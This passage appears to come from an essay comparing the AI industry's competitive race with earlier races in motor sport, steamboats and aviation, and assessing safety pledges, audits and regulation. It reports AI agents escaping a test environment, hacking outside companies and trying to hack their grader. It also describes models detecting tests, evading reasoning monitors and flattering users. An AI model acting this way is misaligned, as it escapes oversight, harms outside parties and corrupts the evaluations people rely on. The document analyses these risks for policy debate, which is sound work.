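Anthropic rewrote its strictest rules, and OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its own, around the time those rules might have become expensive to follow. A company gives up little when it promises something about much more powerful models, so its behaviour as its models approach that level is better evidence of how far it will go for safety. At that stage, OpenAI accepted a costly delay, while Anthropic removed a promise that might have required one.

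### Faults that customers notice

Customers can force a quick response when they dislike how a model behaves. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised obviously bad ideas. Users complained and shared examples, chief executive Sam Altman promised to start fixing it the same day, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a few days. Adler cites reliability problems like this as an area where competition is useful. Once one company solves such a problem, its rivals face more pressure to solve it too.

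But customers had also helped cause the flattery. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Many people enjoy flattery in a single conversation and object only when it becomes ridiculous. Competition for users may therefore eliminate extreme flattery but still reward a milder kind that does more harm over time.

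Customers have much less influence over dangers they can't see. Someone using a chatbot to write emails can't tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, whether a thief could copy it, or whether it would sabotage research inside the company that built it. Even a customer who knew would be little safer after switching, because the harm could fall on anyone. Filters meant to block questions about weapons can also annoy customers by blocking harmless ones.

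Anthropic nevertheless introduced such filters in May 2025, and says it did so at a reasonable cost. This is better evidence for a race to the top than the withdrawal of a flattering chatbot, because few customers were asking for the filters. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for fear that the next set of safeguards would be less affordable.

### What Petri measures

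An audit could expose some of these hidden faults before they cause harm. Rinehart relies on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI system, the auditor, then acts it out with the model under test over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any actions the model takes. It might give the model a job at a fictional company and let it discover fraud. A separate AI system reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery, sabotage, willingness to help with misuse and other bad behaviour. The scores measure how a model behaves in staged situations, not how often it causes harm in use.

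In Anthropic's first published trial, on 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Rinehart describes the trend over 2025 in words rather than scores:

| Company | Change over 2025, according to Rinehart |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Improved |
| OpenAI | Significant progress |
| Google | Significant progress |
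| xAI | "a different story altogether" |

xAI, the exception, weakens the argument that competition favours alignment. It was competing for many of the same customers, so competition was evidently not enough to make a company improve. The difference more likely lies in how much each company cared about alignment or invested in it.

Falling scores may also exaggerate the improvement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed having "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can improve by repeatedly adjusting a model, but added that the measure isn't perfect. These adjustments may make the model behave better, but they may also make it better at the test, especially if it can recognise when an auditor is testing it. Competition would make this problem worse if companies began to advertise their scores.

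Rinehart argues more convincingly that automated audits make alignment easier to work on. But the audits became possible because AI systems had become good enough to run them, and rivalry may or may not have sped up that progress.

### How independent grades have moved

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers evidence up to 3 June, so it doesn't include OpenAI's pause over Astra. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Two of those areas, harm that models do now and preparation for extreme risks from future AI, appear in the last two columns of the table.

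| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade, and only Meta got a higher one. OpenAI's fall could be tiny, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI and DeepSeek fell much further. Except in Meta's case, the gap between careful and careless companies mostly widened, when it should have narrowed if competition were pulling the careless companies towards the standard of the careful ones.

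The best overall grade rose only from C to C+ in about a year and a half, while AI models became far more powerful. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and no other company did better than a D+, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, and the institute changed some of the indicators between editions. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the institute's questionnaire. Answering it is one of the indicators, so part of xAI's fall may reflect secrecy. Companies also get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

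The difference between the last two columns fits the idea that companies work harder on faults that customers notice. The top three companies all did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other six failed existential safety. However, nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so the low grades on existential safety also reflect how hard the problem is.

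The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Over the same period, most of them published longer and more detailed frameworks, as American and European legal deadlines approached.

A newer comparison covers the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that leading models differ greatly in how safely they behave when acting on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. If customers start using such comparisons, they could reward some kinds of safety they can't now judge for themselves, much as car buyers did after Euro NCAP began publishing its ratings.

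### Which changes competition caused

| Change | Role of competition | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Strong: the company gives it as a reason | Unclear tests, little regulation |
| OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival is careless | Strong: the rule is about rivals | None obvious |
| OpenAI shortens testing | Probably strong, according to insiders | Automated tests |
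| Safety frameworks spread | Some copying | Summit deadlines, then laws |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering update | Moderate: users could leave | Public embarrassment |
| Audit scores improve | Uncertain | Better auditing tools |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Probably pushed the other way | Its own framework, a security incident |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Little sign of any | A lawsuit |

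The last row is the clearest example of liability. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, which announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week later. More families have sued since. Lawsuits can put pressure on a company even when few customers leave, but they usually need an identifiable victim and a harm that has already happened. They are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe whose damages no company could afford to pay.

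The strongest evidence that competition weakens safety concerns companies' safety promises and the time they spend on testing. It doesn't show how many people, if any, have been harmed as a result. The evidence that competition improves safety is strongest for faults that annoy or embarrass paying customers, and much weaker for dangers to everyone else.

The companies also had some choice in how they responded to competition. Anthropic gave up its promise before a careless rival had forced it to, and OpenAI slowed its most advanced model when rivals could have overtaken it. Google DeepMind strengthened its security, though it warned that it could not get the full benefit if it acted alone. A company that justifies a risk by citing competition should therefore have to show what it would have lost by being more careful.

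## How the AI race resembles and differs from the other cases

How much a company loses by being careful depends partly on the kind of race it is in. The older races differed in five ways that affected whether they became safer. In this table, a failure is survivable if people can recover from it and then change the technology.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Are failures visible and survivable? | Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Does the same work serve speed and safety? | Can a rule-maker bind every competitor? |
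|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula One | Mostly drivers, earlier also spectators | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| NASCAR | Drivers, pit crews, spectators | Yes | Mostly | Little | Yes |
| Steamboats | Passengers and crew | Yes | Yes, once inspectors tested boilers | Partly | For passenger boats, from 1852 |
| Railway races | Passengers and crew | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, though the companies set their own speed limit |
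| Air races | Pilots, sometimes spectators | Yes | Teams often tested too little | Little | Weakly |
| Airliner makers | Passengers and crew | Yes, at a high cost | Usually, with deadly exceptions | Partly | Yes, through national regulators |
| US airlines | Passengers and crew | Yes | Mostly | Little | Yes |
| Firearms | Targets, bystanders and users | Yes | Well for bursting or dropping | Partly | Only in some places |
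| AI | Users and bystanders | Often hidden, survivable so far | Unreliably | Partly | No |

On these measures, AI is closer to the steamboat trade before 1852 than to Formula One. Like AI companies, steamboat captains had eager customers, weak rules and machines that few people understood. Boiler explosions, however, were easier to notice than some AI failures.

### Who bears the harm

A racing driver who ignores a danger may be killed by it. AI can also harm its users, for example when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but the dangers that worry developers most, such as AI-assisted attacks or AI systems that escape control, would mainly hurt people who had no part in building or buying the system. AI resembles firearms in this respect, and sellers of both have more reason to protect customers than strangers.

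AI developers are a little like racing drivers, because a global catastrophe would harm them too. Like the drivers who followed Jackie Stewart, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* knew the danger from their own work and believed that nobody could slow down alone without falling behind. But the drivers refused to race at Spa, while the signatories kept working and asked the government for help. One Anthropic researcher did resign in September 2026 with a warning about the threat to humanity (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but a single resignation hurts a company much less than a boycott.

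### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI calling the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and went looking for the answers. Ten days after the disclosure, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the agents had reached more outside organisations than OpenAI first thought.

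In his September essay, Amodei observed that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. As a warning, it did far less harm than the fatal accidents at Le Mans and Imola that changed motor racing.

However, the incident was much harder to detect than a crash. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* says the agents began trying to get out in May and went undetected for a time. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* says Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on 16 July and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was.

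A company may be able to keep such a failure quiet if no outsider notices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged them. An expert quoted by Scientific American suspected that some companies had been less forthcoming than OpenAI.

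OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, but *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed things that OpenAI had still not disclosed. Air crash investigators don't have to rely on an airline's goodwill for such information. Macrae proposes them as a model for AI safety, and dates the first independent crash investigation to 1912 and Britain's investigation body to 1915. Aviation therefore had professional investigators long before it had safe airliners, and AI could have them now too.

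Later AI failures may be harder to survive. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other experts may think this forecast is far too early, but the possible scale of the harm still sets AI apart from the older races. A car crash can hurt only the people near the car, so Formula One could survive 28 driver deaths at championship meetings before it became much safer around 1980. If AI failures grow with the power of the models, developers may have fewer chances to learn from them.

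### Tests that a model can recognise

A carbon-fibre chassis behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. De Havilland still drew the wrong conclusions from its tests of the Comet cabin, because it had accidentally strengthened the section it was testing.

AI models add a further problem because they can sometimes detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model it released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every check and then cause harm in use.

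In a close parallel from the car industry, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could detect an emissions test. Some of the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI developer might accidentally train a model to behave differently during tests, because training rewards whatever earns a good score. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI companies can likewise monitor models in ordinary use, but this would reveal a dangerous model only after it had been deployed.

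The July incident exposed two other weaknesses. The agents tried to cheat, and according to Amodei they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The second weakness was that the test itself caused the harm. A crash test rarely endangers anyone outside the laboratory, but a test of hacking skill can if the agents get out.

Tests of AI are still useful, especially for finding dangerous abilities, but developers can trust a result that reveals a danger more than one that doesn't. If a model hacks a well-protected system in a test, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be hiding it. Similarly, a model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have detected that it was being tested.

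### Whether the same work serves speed and safety

Some alignment work helps AI companies compete, much as better brakes help a driver lap faster, because customers want a model that does what they ask. More capable AI can also protect people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that smarter AI strengthens defences against cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI.

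Progress has also given safety researchers more useful models to study. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. This is a stronger argument than a general appeal to progress, because it explains how more capable models could lead to better safety work. But Amodei now uses it to argue for slowing down, so that researchers have time to learn from the models they already have.

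In a racing car, engine power and crash protection are largely separate, so the FIA could limit power while requiring more protection. Capability and safety are harder to separate in an AI model. The ability to find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. Customers also value an agent that keeps trying when something blocks its way, but such an agent is more likely to find a way out of its test environment.

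Other safety work brings no such benefit. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after July uses computing power that could have gone towards faster progress, just as a halo adds weight to a Formula One car. Competition gives companies little reason to adopt this kind of protection, so its adoption depends on rules or the companies' own judgement.

### Who can bind every competitor

No organisation has the power over AI that the FIA has over Formula One. In the United States, AI companies' main agreement with the federal government is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super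 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In Congress, two representatives cited the July incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models (Entrepreneur's *OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company*). But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported at the end of November that states had so far led AI regulation.

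The best-known example is California's law, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those fines are small for companies that spend billions on computing, and the law doesn't let the state order anyone to slow down.

The European Union has stronger powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers matter to a company with many European customers. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so it gives the Commission less control over internal tests like the one in July.

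No international body can impose safety rules on both American and Chinese companies. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would not restrict companies in either country.

Aviation offers some evidence of what strong rules can do for AI itself. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, studied how the aviation industry was adopting AI and found a slow race to the top, with little sign of a race to the bottom. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, stresses that the industry took a measured approach, starting with uses that weren't critical to safety.

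This is encouraging, but it describes a heavily regulated industry before today's AI agents existed. An airliner maker generally can't carry passengers with a new flight system until a regulator approves it, so it gains little by rushing an untested one to market. Hunt also notes that AI developers release new versions faster than the aviation industry does, and that machine-learning models are harder to inspect than traditional software. Both differences would make aviation's approval system hard to apply to frontier AI. Still, the finding shows that companies can adopt AI without racing to the bottom, at least where they need a regulator's approval first.

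Public expectations differ as well. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by Huamani and Chan, said people tolerate significant AI failures but don't tolerate airliner crashes. That may change if more AI failures hurt people.

### What followed the July incident

The incident did slow OpenAI, which paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also added to the pressure for a wider slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

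*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown. It made the request because AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved. In *STATEMENT*, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees who signed and called for mandatory rules.

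In August 2026, the columnist M.G. Siegler compared the lull in AI development to a yellow flag in Formula One in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. The virtual safety car solved a similar problem in Formula One by making every driver slow down at once.

Some state lawmakers wanted something like that for AI. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), the sponsors of what they considered the three strongest state laws on frontier AI described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" and called for an agreement to pace development.

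Nine days later, the heads of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published a three-step plan that morning, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it in public. The steps were:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
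2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

By December, Anthropic had begun the first step. The second step was harder, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. The hotline with China was a small start on the third.

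The companies had also slowed some of their own work. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. If this was a new breakout, it resembles the crashes of the Comet, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX that each followed an earlier accident with probably the same cause. On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

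Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It could still use the model for safety research during that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total.

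On the same day, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. But the companies still had no common limit. In December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. The British railway companies could enforce their agreement by timing trains, but AI companies first have to agree on what to measure.

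The July incident therefore led to delays and much public agreement, but no new rule that bound every competitor. The FIA changed its rules within months of Imola. It already had the authority to do so, whereas governments would have to create that authority for AI.

### The case against slowing

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts in September, and that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those warning that a slowdown would help America's adversaries. China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

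Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from, and worse American algorithms and models to steal. The United States would then lose less of its lead by slowing down, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress. China could still improve its own methods while American companies waited.

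Sacks also suspected the companies' motives. He wrote that if they really wanted to slow down, they could do it without waiting for the government, and that otherwise their campaign was probably a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large companies can indeed afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. The later delays at OpenAI and Anthropic weaken his suspicion, since no law required them, but a company can accept a short delay and still want rules that favour it.

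Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. OpenAI adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which an agreement between the leading companies might make worse.

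These drawbacks have to be weighed against the safety gained from the extra time, and supporters of a slowdown disagree about how large that gain would be. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused to slow down, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

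The strength of the China objection therefore depends on how long the safety work takes. If it takes a year, the United States might be able to give up part of its lead to do it and still stay ahead. If it takes a decade, slowing down alone wouldn't provide enough time, but neither would racing, because the winner would reach dangerous capabilities years before anyone knew how to control them.
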